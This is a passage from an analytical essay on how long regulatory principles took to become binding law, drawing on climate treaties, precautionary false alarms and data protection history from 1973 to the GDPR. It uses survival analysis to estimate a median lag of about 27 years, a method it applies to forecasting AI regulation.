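The convention has bound its members from the start to report their greenhouse gas emissions and what they are doing about them. Industrialised countries had to send their first reports within six months. For cutting emissions, the convention gave industrialised countries only the "aim" of returning to their 1990 level, in wording too loose to enforce.

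The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 was meant to do for climate what Montreal had done for ozone. Industrialised countries took on binding targets that together would bring their emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels, averaged over 2008 to 2012. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period, and lost the right to sell emission permits. But the protocol did not enter into force until February 2005, and the United States never ratified it. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, gave notice in 2011 that it was leaving, and so avoided the penalty. An amendment with targets for 2013 to 2020 did not enter into force until 31 December 2020.

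The Kyoto Protocol could penalize only countries that remained members. Members of the Montreal Protocol could use trade restrictions to make staying out expensive, but Kyoto had no trade measures against non-members. It also couldn't target a small group of producers, because nearly every business and household burned fossil fuels. Substitutes for those fuels were expensive in 1997.

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 legally requires each member to submit a national target, replace it every five years with one that goes further, and report regularly on emissions and progress. But each member chooses the level of its target and does not break the agreement merely by missing it, as long as it pursues measures aimed at meeting it. A committee oversees compliance in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" manner. The United States held up the final session because the text said that developed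 countries "shall" take on economy-wide targets, which might have required the approval of the US Senate. The chair had the verb changed to "should".

Even a binding duty to report can go unenforced. New climate targets were due on 10 February 2025, but only about a dozen of nearly 200 members met the deadline. Many of the others submitted theirs later that year.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that a country is not free to choose any climate target it likes, and must use its best efforts to achieve the one it sets. The opinion is not binding, though national courts may rely on it. The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026. That month President Trump also ordered the country's withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention, and that withdrawal takes effect a year after formal notice. As of 2026, the remaining countries must set targets, report on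 them and make an effort to meet them, but no international authority can penalise them for falling short.

Some countries have gone further in domestic law. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, passed 16 years after the convention, set fully binding limits on national emissions. In 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's plan for meeting them was unlawful because it lacked detail. But the Act covers only one country, which emits about 1% of the world's carbon dioxide.

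| Principle | Start of the count | End of the count | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DDT on crops (US) | 1963, science advisers' report | end of 1972, ban applies | nearly 10 |
| Control of asbestos dust (Britain) | 1898, inspector's warning | 1931, first rules | 33 |
| The same, with a later end point | 1898 | 1969, new rules | 71 |
| No asbestos (Britain) | 1964, cancer link accepted | 1999, ban applies | 35 |
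| No CFCs in most sprays (US) | 1974, scientific warning | 1978, manufacture stops | 4 |
| Limits on CFCs (international) | 1985, Vienna Convention | 1989, Montreal in force | 4 |
| Reports on emissions (international) | 1992, framework convention | 1994, convention in force | 2 |
| Penalties for missing a climate target (international) | 1992, framework convention | unfinished in 2026 | 34 so far |

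The three asbestos counts and the one for sprays start from a scientific finding or an inspector's warning, because no official body had yet written down what should be done. This probably makes them a little too long to compare with the rest. The last row treats Kyoto's targets as a rule that did not survive, like the American child labour law of 1916.

### The cost of acting too early

The EEA's first volume contained only cases of late action, and a collection chosen that way will always make early action look wise. The editors had asked industry for examples of unnecessary early action but received none they considered suitable. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, Hansen and Tickner therefore searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody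 had called a false alarm.

To count as a real false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. The authorities must have taken regulatory action against a suspected risk, and later evidence must have shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. Only four of the 88 qualified:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a crop disease to return in force.
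- In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that does not seem to operate in people.
- For years American regulators were reluctant to allow irradiation, which kills germs in food.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain. In another third, such as long-term use of mobile phones, the science was still unsettled. The rest included scares on which no authority had acted, such as the false link between the measles vaccine and autism, and cases in which removing one risk would have created another.

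The harm from the four false alarms was mostly financial. The worst was the swine flu programme, which had a budget of $135 million and vaccinated 40 million people before it stopped, and some died from side effects of the vaccine. That harm was serious, but far smaller than the Dutch estimate of the harm from delayed action on asbestos in one small country. Only the saccharin and irradiation cases involved restrictions on a product or technology, so the list provides little evidence about the harm from an unnecessary ban.

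Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised the journal article on which the chapter builds. Cox welcomed the idea of counting false alarms but objected that the researchers had labelled highly uncertain risks as "real". According to Cox, they had sometimes treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and sometimes mistaken a statistical association for a proven cause. Cox argued that a researcher using such criteria would find few false alarms even if there were many.

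The objection has force because a case counted as a false alarm only if scientists were confident that there was no danger, while weaker evidence could be enough to classify a risk as real. If all the unsettled cases proved harmless and regulators had acted in each, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to about 33. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently. The figure of 4 in 88 also doesn't show what share of early rules turn out to be mistaken, because the 88 cases were a list of complaints, not a sample of early rules.

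## Data protection: from fair information practices to the GDPR

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. It is the closest precedent for AI law because it deals with computer systems and often with the same companies and regulators. Governments and experts agreed early on what its principles should be, whereas asbestos makers could dispute for decades how much harm their product did. Gellman (2025), in *Fair Information Practices*, dates the international agreement to the late 1970s. Even so, the European Union has had a common data protection law for business only since 1998, and the United States still has no general federal one.

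### The five practices of 1973

In 1972 the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare asked a committee to study how computers were affecting records about people. Most members probably felt no urgency at first, but they changed their minds after hearing more than 100 witnesses. *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, the committee's July 1973 report, concluded that computerised records increasingly affected people's lives, while people had less and less control over how organisations used them. It proposed five rules, now known as the fair information practices. The table matches them with the Privacy Act that Congress passed in 1974, the privacy guidelines that the OECD adopted in 1980, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

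| Practice of 1973 | Privacy Act | OECD guidelines | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record system may be secret | agencies publish a notice of each system | openness | organisations tell people what they collect and why |
| People can find out what a record says about them and how it is used | right to inspect and copy | individual participation | right of access |
| No use for a new purpose without consent | limits on disclosure, with exceptions | purpose specification, use limitation | purpose limitation, with exceptions |
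| People can correct their records | right to ask for a correction | individual participation | right to rectification |
| Data must be reliable and safe from misuse | duties of accuracy and security | data quality, security safeguards | accuracy, security |

The OECD's other two principles limit how much data an organisation may collect and make someone accountable for following the rules. The HEW committee had already asked for a version of accountability, in which each organisation would name one person responsible for its system.

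The GDPR matches the earlier principles closely but not perfectly. Under the OECD's openness principle, which Wisconsin DATCP's *International Privacy Laws* reproduces, people should be able to find out easily that personal data exist and who controls them. The EU's 1995 law generally required organisations to notify an authority, which kept a public register. The GDPR replaced this with internal records that only the authority can demand to see. It is therefore weaker than the 1995 law in one respect when it comes to preventing secret systems.

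The committee also asked Congress for a single federal code covering all automated personal data systems, including those of private companies. Violations would carry civil and criminal penalties, and people could sue for punitive damages, alone or as a group. Because the report came from an official body and asked for a law, July 1973 is a good statement date for the United States. It is less suitable for Europe, because the committee had read a Swedish government report from 1972, a British committee had listed ten similar principles that year, and the German state of Hesse already had a law.

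### The United States: agencies, sectors and states

Congress acted quickly on government records, partly because the Watergate scandal had shown how a president's staff could misuse them. President Ford signed the Privacy Act on 31 December 1974, and it took effect in September 1975, a little over two years after the HEW report. *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* counts the report among the more significant influences on the Act. According to Creative Computing (1976), a magazine for computer hobbyists, the Act required agencies to tell people what legal authority allowed them to request information, whether answering was voluntary, and how they would use the answer.

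The Act covered paper files as well as computerized ones, which was more than the committee had asked for. But it didn't cover businesses, and apart from a provision on Social Security numbers, it bound only federal agencies. An agency could also pass on data without consent for a "routine use" that it had announced and considered compatible with the original purpose. The Senate had wanted a permanent privacy board, but Congress created only a temporary study commission, so individuals had to enforce most of the Act by suing.

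In 1977 the study commission advised against one code for the whole private sector and recommended separate rules for different kinds of records. Congress has broadly followed that approach, often slowly. It passed a law on video rentals in 1988, about a year after a newspaper published a list of films that the Supreme Court nominee Robert Bork had rented. It passed a law on children's data online in 1998 and one on banks in 1999. Congress passed the statute covering medical records in 1996, but most hospitals and insurers did not have to follow its privacy rules until 2003.

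Meanwhile, federal bodies kept restating the principles. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) listed notice and choice first among the core principles in *Fair Information Practice Principles* (1998). In 2000 it asked Congress for an online privacy law, but it dropped the request the next year under a new chairman. The Department of Homeland Security issued another version of the principles in 2008, as did the White House in 2012 (American Law Institute, 2024). The United States has never put the principles into one general federal law, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *A Review of the Fair Information Principles*.

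The states have partly filled the gap. California passed the first broad consumer privacy law in 2018, and it took effect in 2020. By November 2026, 23 states had such laws, according to a technology trade association's press release, *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation* (Jones, 2026). Four of them passed their laws in 2026, and none of these is in force yet. Louisiana's and Oklahoma's take effect on 1 January 2027 and Alabama's on 1 May 2027, according to *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again*, by the law firm Wiley. Vermont's takes effect in 2028.

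These laws also leave gaps. *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (Solove, 2026) explains that most aim to exempt small businesses, many exempt non-profit organisations, and all exempt data that federal laws on health, education or finance already cover. Delaware's law now applies to companies that handle the data of at least 35,000 consumers, a threshold that falls to 10,000 in 2027.

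Congress has come close to passing a general privacy law once. In 2022 a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it, according to Legis1, which covers Congress. Quinlan (2026) mistakenly writes in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* that the bill never left committee. A second bipartisan attempt failed in 2024. In April 2026 House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act, which would let people require companies to delete their data, correct errors in it and stop selling it. By September an expert at IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, had told Quinlan that the chance of a comprehensive law passing in 2026 was "vanishingly small".

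The 2026 bill would require less than the HEW committee recommended in 1973. According to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), companies could collect what is reasonably necessary for the purposes they have disclosed, and would need advance consent only for sensitive data. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, objected that a company could do as it pleased by writing a broad privacy policy. People could not sue under the bill and would depend on the FTC and state attorneys general to enforce it.

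### Europe: from Hesse to the GDPR

Hesse passed the world's first data protection law in 1970. It covered only the state's administration, but created an independent commissioner to monitor compliance. Sweden passed the first national law in 1973, shortly before HEW published its report. The Swedish law required anyone in government or business who wanted to keep a computerised register of people to get a licence from a new Data Inspection Board. West Germany followed in 1977 and France in 1978.

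The French law also barred public bodies and companies from judging a person's behaviour based solely on an automated profile. The EU laws of 1995 and 2016 set related limits on automated decisions. Part of the AI principle of human control was therefore binding in France four decades before the OECD wrote its AI principles.

By the late 1970s, governments worried that different national laws would obstruct the flow of data between countries. The OECD responded with non-binding guidelines in September 1980. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, drew up a binding treaty, Convention 108, which opened for signature in January 1981 and came into force in October 1985. Joining was voluntary, but countries that joined had to put the treaty's principles into their own law.

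The European Commission proposed a law for all member states in 1990, and the EU adopted it as the Data Protection Directive in October 1995. A directive sets goals that each member state must then meet through its own laws. The deadline was October 1998, but several states missed it, and France did not fully comply until 2004. The Directive also left penalties to the member states. The British regulator could not impose fines until 2010. In 2014 the French regulator fined Google €150,000, the most it could then impose, for breaching the privacy rules.

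The GDPR removed most of these differences. As a regulation, it applies directly in every member state. Authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission proposed it in January 2012, the EU adopted it in April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018.

| Who has to obey | Start of the count | End of the count | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
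| US federal agencies | 1973, HEW report | 1975, Privacy Act applies | 2 |
| Larger businesses in California | 1973, HEW report | 2020, state law applies | 47 |
| US businesses in general | 1973, HEW report | unfinished in 2026 | 53 so far |
| Organisations in the EU | 1980, OECD guidelines | 1998, Directive's deadline | 18 |
| The same, with large fines | 1980, OECD guidelines | 2018, GDPR applies | 38 |

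Starting the European counts in 1973 would add seven years to each. Choosing between 1998 and 2018 as the end date is like choosing between the steamboat Acts of 1838 and 1852, though the Directive was a much better law than the 1838 Act. Under the Directive, many national authorities could inspect organisations and order them to stop using data. 1998 is a reasonable end date for a small firm, but 2018 is better for a company of Google's size, for which a fine of €150,000 was hardly a punishment.

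*Accountability in AI* (Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2021) starts from the same 1980 guidelines when it claims that AI has moved towards regulation twice as fast as data protection did. It describes the guidelines as recommendations to the European Council, but the OECD addressed them to its member governments. These included the United States, which endorsed the guidelines, so Europe and the United States had accepted the same text.

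### Why European business was bound first

The Commission had an economic reason to propose a common law. In 1990 seven of the twelve member states had general data protection laws, and five, including Italy and Spain, had none. A company could escape a strict law by moving its records across a border, unless an authority stopped the transfer. In 1989 the French authority let Fiat send staff records from France to Italy only after Fiat's Italian company had promised by contract to protect them. More decisions like this would have obstructed the single market that the member states planned to complete by the end of 1992. The Directive required every member state to protect personal data to a common standard and, in return, forbade them to block transfers to one another on privacy grounds. Because it was a single-market law, governments could adopt it by a qualified majority, so no single country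 could veto it.

A market needs a common rule, but that rule could have been weak. The existing authorities mattered here. The political scientist Abraham Newman has argued that national data protection authorities, which could block transfers and had formed a cross-border network, pushed a reluctant Commission to act. The Fiat case supports this. The United States had no such authority, because Congress had dropped the proposed privacy board in 1974. The FTC took up privacy in the 1990s, but it had many other duties and its position changed with its leadership.

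Companies fought data protection laws in both Europe and the United States, so industry opposition only partly explains why the laws differ. Direct marketers and banks attacked the European Commission's 1990 draft, and the Commission rewrote it in 1992. Members of the European Parliament later proposed nearly 4,000 amendments to the GDPR, many of them in line with what companies wanted. This opposition delayed the European laws but did not stop them. In the United States, it was enough to keep the Privacy Act from covering businesses, because no public body with powers comparable to those in Europe was pressing to include them.

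American industry's position has since changed. The trade association that produced the 2026 count of state laws wants a national framework, because complying with many different laws is expensive. But the SECURE Data Act would override state laws on the matters it covers. Democrats objected at the June hearing that Californians would lose the right to have all data brokers delete their data in one step. David Saunders, a privacy lawyer, told Quinlan that some earlier bills failed because lawmakers from California and other states would not give up their own laws. Differences between national laws helped Europe agree on a common rule, whereas differences between American state laws create demand for one but also divide its supporters over how strong it should be.

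Some people instead credit Europe's memory of dictatorships that used files to persecute people. That memory may have influenced the German laws, but Italy and Greece had lived under dictatorships too, and neither passed a general data protection law until after the Directive required one.

### The spread of data protection laws

Sweden became the first country with a data privacy law in 1973, and by March 2025 Greenleaf counted 172 countries with one (*172 countries with data privacy laws*, 2025). An average of 3.3 countries a year have joined since 1973, and 5.4 a year since 2020. The IAPP's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* lists 179 out of 240, but the totals are not quite comparable because the IAPP counts jurisdictions.

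European law has shaped many other countries' data protection laws. In *Now 157 Countries*, Greenleaf found that most of the twelve laws passed in the year to March 2022 drew substantially on the GDPR. CEPA, a think tank, says countries copy it because many share Europe's concerns and because they want data to keep flowing to and from Europe. The GDPR restricts transfers to countries without adequate protection, so a government that adopts similar rules can make trade easier for its companies. This restriction is milder than the Montreal Protocol's ban on buying CFCs from non-members, but it also gives outsiders a reason to adopt the rules.

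Greenleaf counts enacted laws, but officials may start enforcing them much later. IAPP reports that India recently issued the rules needed to bring its data protection act into force, and that Ecuador and Indonesia introduced agencies to enforce statutes they already had. A forecaster who treated all 172 laws as finished cases would therefore underestimate the lag. The laws are also not independent cases, since many copied the same European model.

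### Slow enforcement after 2018

When a company operates in several EU countries, the authority in the country where it has its main European base normally leads the case. It investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute by vote. The arrangement saves companies from dealing with dozens of regulators, but it sent many of the largest cases to Ireland, where Meta, Google and other American companies have their European headquarters.

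Complaints filed on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, show how much the speed of enforcement could depend on which national authority handled a case. The Austrian campaign group noyb complained that Google, Facebook and Instagram were forcing users to agree to the use of their data. Google's Irish office did not yet control the processing in question, so the French authority could act alone, and it fined Google €50 million in January 2019, eight months after the complaint. The complaints about Facebook and Instagram went to Ireland. In 2021 the Irish authority circulated a draft decision that accepted Facebook's main legal argument and proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million for Facebook. Other authorities objected, and the European Data Protection Board overruled the Irish view in December 2022. In January 2023, more than four and a half years after the complaints, the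 Irish authority announced fines of €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram.

The cases were not identical, so the procedure may not explain the whole difference. But other cross-border cases took as long or longer. LinkedIn was fined €310 million in October 2024 in a case that began with a French complaint in 2018. An authority can move much faster when a company has no European base, as Italy's did against ChatGPT in 2023.

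Fines were small at first. In the first nine months authorities imposed about €56 million, nearly all of it the Google fine. By January 2025 the total had reached about €5.9 billion, and Recording Law's *World Data Privacy Laws* puts the fines for 2025 alone at more than €1.2 billion. Companies have paid less than these figures, because they can appeal and often do not have to pay until the courts have decided. Fines also do not change conduct at once. Meta began asking European users for consent to personalised advertising only in November 2023, and offered a paid subscription to those who refused.

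In 2025 the EU adopted a regulation to speed up cross-border GDPR cases. It sets deadlines, normally of 12 to 15 months, and applies from 2027, nine years after the GDPR began to apply.

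## Turning a few cases into an estimate

The waits in labour, medicine, the environment and data protection ranged from seven months to more than half a century. A forecaster who wants a single figure has to decide how to count a general American privacy law, which Congress has still not passed 53 years after the HEW report. Leaving it out removes the slowest case and makes the typical wait look shorter, while entering it as 53 years treats the law as if it had passed this year.

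Medical statisticians face the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a study. They use survival analysis, which estimates the share of patients still alive after any given time and counts each unfinished case for as long as it was observed. Applied to principles, the method estimates the share still unenforced. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) illustrates it with a trial of 164 lung cancer patients. Of those who had radiotherapy alone, 81% relapsed, compared with 69% of those who also had chemotherapy. These percentages don't show how long patients stayed well before relapsing. The survival estimates show that half the patients had relapsed by 232 days with radiotherapy alone, and by 402 days with both treatments.

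### The Kaplan–Meier estimate by hand

The usual formula is the Kaplan–Meier estimate:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₖ/nₖ)

S(t) is the estimated share of principles still not binding after t years. The product has one factor for each lag of up to t years at which at least one principle became binding. In each factor, n is the number of principles still waiting just before that lag, and d is the number that became binding at that lag. An unfinished case counts toward n until the year we stop counting, but never toward d.

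Of the seven principles in the calculation, one became binding after 10 years, which leaves 6/7 not yet binding. One of the remaining six became binding after 15 years, so that share falls to 6/7 × 5/6 = 5/7.

| Lag in years | Principle | Waiting just before (n) | Factor | Share still unenforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No DDT on US crops | 7 | 6/7 | 86% |
| 15 | International limits on CFCs | 6 | 5/6 | 71% |
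| 18 | Data protection in the EU | 5 | 4/5 | 57% |
| 27 | Consent to research in the US | 4 | 3/4 | 43% |
| 34 | Limits on child labour in the US | 3 | 2/3 | 29% |
| 37 | Limits on factory children's hours in Britain | 2 | 1/2 | 14% |
| 53, unfinished | General privacy law in the US | 1 | none | 14% |

The median lag is 27 years, which is when the share of principles not yet binding first drops below half. A mean would be less useful because it depends on when, if ever, Congress passes a privacy law.

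The ozone lag starts with Molina and Rowland's 1974 paper, although two chemists are not a body with standing. Starting from the Vienna Convention of 1985 would make the lag 4 years, but would leave out the years when American agencies had already restricted aerosol sprays and UNEP was drafting the treaty. The first official statement probably came between those dates. The median lag across the cases is 27 years with either starting date.

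Because the unfinished case is also the longest, simple counting would have produced the same shares. The formula changes the result when an unfinished case falls in the middle. Penalties for missing a climate target, for example, have been pending for 34 years. Adding that case makes eight principles, half of which are not yet binding after 27 years. Four remain just before year 34, when the American child labour law takes effect and the share falls to 3/4 of a half, or 37.5%. The climate case is one of those four because, as *Using interpretable survival analysis to assess hospital length of stay* explains, the number remaining includes cases whose count stops at exactly that point. The climate case then leaves the calculation, so two principles remain until year 37, when one becomes binding and the share falls to about 19%.

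One defensible decision about a single case can lower the median of 27 years by up to nine years. Without the unfinished privacy case there are six lags, and exactly half of the principles are still not binding between year 18 and year 27. Statisticians have two rules for choosing a median from such a range. In an answer to a user of the statistics program R, Lumley (2005), in *What is median in survfit*, gives a line of code that picks the first lag at which the share still not binding is at or below one half, which here is 18. R Documentation's *Quantiles from a survfit object* describes a function that returns the midpoint of the range, which is 22.5. Keeping the privacy case and adding the American drug law of 1938, counted as 5 years from the bill of 1933, also changes the median to 18 or 22.5.

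### The same cases counted to enactment

Legislatures and agencies often adopted a rule well before anyone enforced it. The lag to first enactment was 6 years for British factory children, 9 for DDT, 12 for American child labour, 13 for CFCs, 15 for EU data protection and 27 for research consent. The American privacy law is still unfinished after 53 years. The median of the seven lags is 13 years, less than half the median to enforcement.

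Nearly all of this difference comes from the two child labour cases, in which the first laws, of 1802 and 1916, failed. If the count ends instead when the lasting laws were passed, in 1833 and 1938, the lags are 9, 13, 15, 27, 34, 37 and 53 (unfinished), and the median returns to 27. In these cases, sound laws were enforced soon after they were passed, but replacing a failed first law took decades. A forecaster should therefore ask whether a new statute is likely to survive in court and whether anyone has the means to enforce it, before counting the principle as binding.

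### How wide the error is

Penn State's *For A Median*, a lesson from a statistics course, shows how to put an error band around a median without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. A randomly chosen principle has an even chance of having become binding in less than the true median time, so the number of the seven cases below that median behaves like the number of heads in seven coin tosses.

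The range from the second-shortest lag to the sixth-shortest, 15 to 37 years, has an 87.5% chance of containing the true median. It misses only if zero, one, six or seven of the seven cases fall below the median. Each case has an even chance of falling below it, as in a coin toss, so 1 + 7 + 7 + 1 = 16 of the 128 possible outcomes give one of those counts. The range from the shortest lag to the longest has a 98.4% chance of containing the median, but it runs from 10 years to an unknown number above 53.

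An uneven range, from the shortest lag to the sixth, gives 10 to 37 years with 93% confidence. That fits Penn State's recommendation of at least 90% and as near 95% as possible. But Penn State's lesson also tells readers to choose the range before collecting the data. Choosing the uneven range afterwards would in effect cut off the inconvenient privacy case.

The error in the shares is just as large. An estimated 57% of principles are still unenforced after 20 years. Greenwood's formula, the standard way to calculate the uncertainty, gives 95% limits of about 20% and 94%. Even these are probably too narrow, since the formula understates the variance in small samples, according to *Methods for Improving the Variance Estimator of the Kaplan–Meier Survival Function*. The limits also apply to one point in time, not to the whole curve. In a simulation with 200 cases per run, *Confidence bands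 in survival analysis* found that the true curve fell outside such limits at some point in 61% of runs.

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent, but they are not. Four of the seven are American and share a Congress and a Constitution. The two data protection cases grew out of nearly the same principles. Adding more countries' data protection laws might not help, because many of them copied the European ones. If the seven cases provide only as much information as five independent ones, the range from the second-shortest lag to the second-longest has a 62.5% chance of containing the true median.

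### Forgotten principles and famous cases

Even a perfect formula gives a wrong answer if the sample is unrepresentative. People remember the principles of 1796 and 1947 because laws eventually followed. If some other board of health passed a resolution in 1796 that no parliament ever took up, no historian would have written about it. *Time for a Change*, a study of how innovations spread, similarly says that a realistic history of inventions and social reforms "would consist mostly of nonstarters".

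Research on legislation has this fault too. *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?* (Mallinson and Jansa, 2025) describes a "pro-innovation bias", which arises because most studies of how laws spread between American states cover laws that many states adopted. One neglected counterexample is a health care agreement that only four states had joined when researchers looked at it.

A few forgotten cases would change the estimate. Suppose the sample missed two principles from before 1970 that never became law. Adding them would bring the sample to nine cases and raise the median from 27 to 34 years. Adding six such principles would bring it to thirteen cases, fewer than half of which ever became binding, so there would be no median. The same problem could affect AI ethics, which has hundreds of guidelines, because a historian in 2060 may remember only those that legislators copied.

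The ordinary formula also cannot distinguish a late law from one that will never come. Mallinson and Jansa point to "cure models", named for patients who recover and never relapse, which estimate the share of cases where the event will never happen. But with only one unfinished case out of seven, there is almost no data for estimating that share.

Choosing famous cases can bias the estimate the other way, toward long lags, because writers like delays that ended badly. A forecaster who filled out the sample from the EEA's *Late lessons from early warnings* would mostly add long lags, such as the 71 years for asbestos dust control. The 1938 drug law is also famous, but for a poisoning followed by quick action. There is no reason to expect these opposing biases to cancel out.

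The general mistake is to choose cases by their outcome. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes repeated the tests from three well-known studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and the conclusion changed each time. To do the same for principles, one would list every statement that bodies of a certain kind issued in a certain period, and only then look up what became of each. Drawing cases at random from that list would remove the bias, but Seawright and Gerring (2008) warn in *Case selection techniques in case study research* that very small random samples can also be seriously misleading.

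The seven cases used here do not come from such a list. They are cases with good records, and all but one ended in a law. The median of 27 therefore mostly reflects how long a principle takes when it does become binding. The wait for principles in general is probably longer.

### Choosing the reference class

A forecaster also has to decide which past cases resemble the one at hand, and here that choice matters more than the arithmetic. *Insights and Pitfalls* notes that arguments about selection bias sometimes stall over which frame of comparison is right.

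An alternative is to look at rules that an agency already has the power to make. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, examined safety standards that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. The standards took between 15 months and 19 years, and the average was more than 7 years. Experts and officials blamed extra procedural requirements, shifting priorities and strict review by the courts. According to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*, a quarter of the standards took ten years or more, and OSHA took 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency.

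Chemicals provide larger samples. A 2014 study led by Rolf Halden, as reported by the Food Packaging Forum, found that 14 years typically passed between the first safety concern about a chemical and appropriate action. The European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a network of campaign groups, analysed 1,109 chemicals that the EU had regulated or was still processing between 2007 and 2022 (*EU's decade-long bureaucratic journey to stop dangerous use of chemicals*, 2022). EEB's *Need for speed on chemical protections in Europe* gives the median times. Identifying the hazard takes an estimated 12 years, discussing control measures takes 1 year and 8 months, and adopting them takes either 5 years and 7 months or 9 years and 3 months, depending on the legal route. These steps add up to 19 to 23 years, but the total is rough because it sums separate medians.

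| Reference class | Start of the wait | End of the wait | Typical years |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA standards | agency begins work | standard issued | over 7 (mean) |
| Chemicals in Halden's study | first safety concern | appropriate action | 14 |
| Chemicals in the EU | work on identifying the hazard | control measures adopted | 19 to 23 |
| The seven principles | written statement | enforcement | 27 (median) |

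These classes measure different things, which explains much of the spread. The OSHA lags exclude the time Congress took to create the agency and give it power, the step that took longest for factory children. DDT is the only one of the seven cases in which federal officials had the necessary power at the start, and its lag of 10 years is close to OSHA's average. This suggests estimating about a decade when an authority can already impose the duty under an existing statute, and using the seven cases when the principle needs a new statute and a new enforcer. As with the choice of dates, a forecaster should choose the class before looking at the lags and also publish the result from the second-best choice.

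### Whether lags have become shorter

Listed by the year in which the count starts, the lags seem to shrink:

- 1796, British factory children: 37 years
- 1904, American child labour: 34
- 1947, research consent: 27
- 1963, DDT: 10
- 1973, American privacy law: 53 and unfinished
- 1974, CFCs: 15
- 1980, EU data protection: 18

A simple test compares each of the seven cases with every other one, which makes 21 pairs. The later principle had the shorter lag in 14 pairs and the longer lag in 7. If the lags were shuffled at random among the cases, the later principle would have the shorter one in at least 14 pairs about 19% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a trend. The evidence looks stronger if the ozone lag is counted from 1985, because the 14 pairs become 16 and the probability falls to 7%.

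But the comparison is biased towards short lags in recent cases. A principle from 1796 has had time to show a lag of 100 years, whereas one from 1980 can have finished by now only if it took 46 years or less. Slow recent cases are all unfinished, and unfinished cases are easy to overlook. Adding just one, the penalties for missing a climate target, almost removes the trend. That principle dates from 1992 and is still not binding. Its lag already equals that of American child labour and exceeds those of four other cases, so its final lag will be longer than all five. We can't yet tell whether it will also exceed the lags for British factory children and the American privacy law. The climate case therefore adds five usable pairs, all pointing towards longer waits, which makes the score 14 pairs for shorter waits and 12 for longer.

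A much larger sample does show faster lawmaking, although of a different kind. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) covers 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020. The chance that a state without a given law would adopt it in a given year rose from about 3% in the early decades to 5% in the most recent. At a steady 3%, a state has an even chance of adopting a law within about 23 years, and at 5% within about 14. More laws reached between 11 and 20 states within ten years, but the share that reached more than 20 did not grow. Since 2000, the best predictor of whether a state adopts a law has been whether states controlled by the same party already have it.

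DellaVigna and Kim measure from the date the first state adopts a law, so their figures show that states copy one another faster than they used to, but not whether the first state acts sooner after someone states a principle. The seven cases do measure that earlier wait, but they are too few to reveal anything except a very large change. A trend alone therefore doesn't justify a shorter estimate, and a forecaster would need a specific reason to think a particular principle will become binding faster.

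### A principle that has already waited seven years

An estimate made in 2026 for a principle first stated in 2019 should account for the seven years it has already gone unenforced. The chance that it is still unenforced t years after it was stated is then S(t) divided by S(7). Dividing by S(7) excludes the cases where a principle was enforced within seven years and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

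No principle in the main sample became binding within seven years, so S(7) is 1 and the update doesn't change the estimate. The median is still 27 years from the statement, or 20 more years. Two of the seven principles had become binding by year 17, so the chance of enforcement within the next ten years is 2/7, or 29%. With so few cases, the 95% interval for that figure is about 4% to 71%.

The update does matter if the sample includes a fast case. With the drug law of 1938 added, S(7) is 7/8 and S(17) is 5/8. S(17)/S(7) is then 5/7, the same as without the drug law, and the median goes back up to 27. This is because a principle that has gone seven years without enforcement can no longer be as fast as the drug law. If the ozone count starts in 1985, that case is also fast, and the chance of enforcement in the next ten years drops from 2/7 (29%) to 1/6 (17%).

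For a principle that has waited 20 years, three of the seven cases drop out. The median for the remaining four is 34 years under Lumley's rule, which leaves 14 more years. The expected date is seven years later than it was for the principle that had waited only seven years, although the remaining wait is shorter.

The sample also understates the chance of enforcement in the near future. None of the seven principles became binding before year 10, but even if 35% of all principles became binding within nine years, a random sample of seven would contain none of them about 5% of the time. A forecaster should leave some probability for the next two or three years, and more if a bill is already moving through the legislature. Once the legislature has passed the rule and set an application date, that date is a better starting point than any median, though the legislature may still postpone it and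 officials may not be ready to enforce the rule by then.

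## What has shortened the lag

A forecaster who expects a principle to become binding in much less than 27 years needs a specific reason. The usual candidates are a disaster, an authority that already has the power to act, conditions on government funding, an industry that wants the rule, and a bill already moving through the legislature. Each explains at least one fast case. But looking only at fast cases means selecting them by outcome, so the forecaster also needs to check each cause against cases where it was present and the law still came slowly.

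### Disasters

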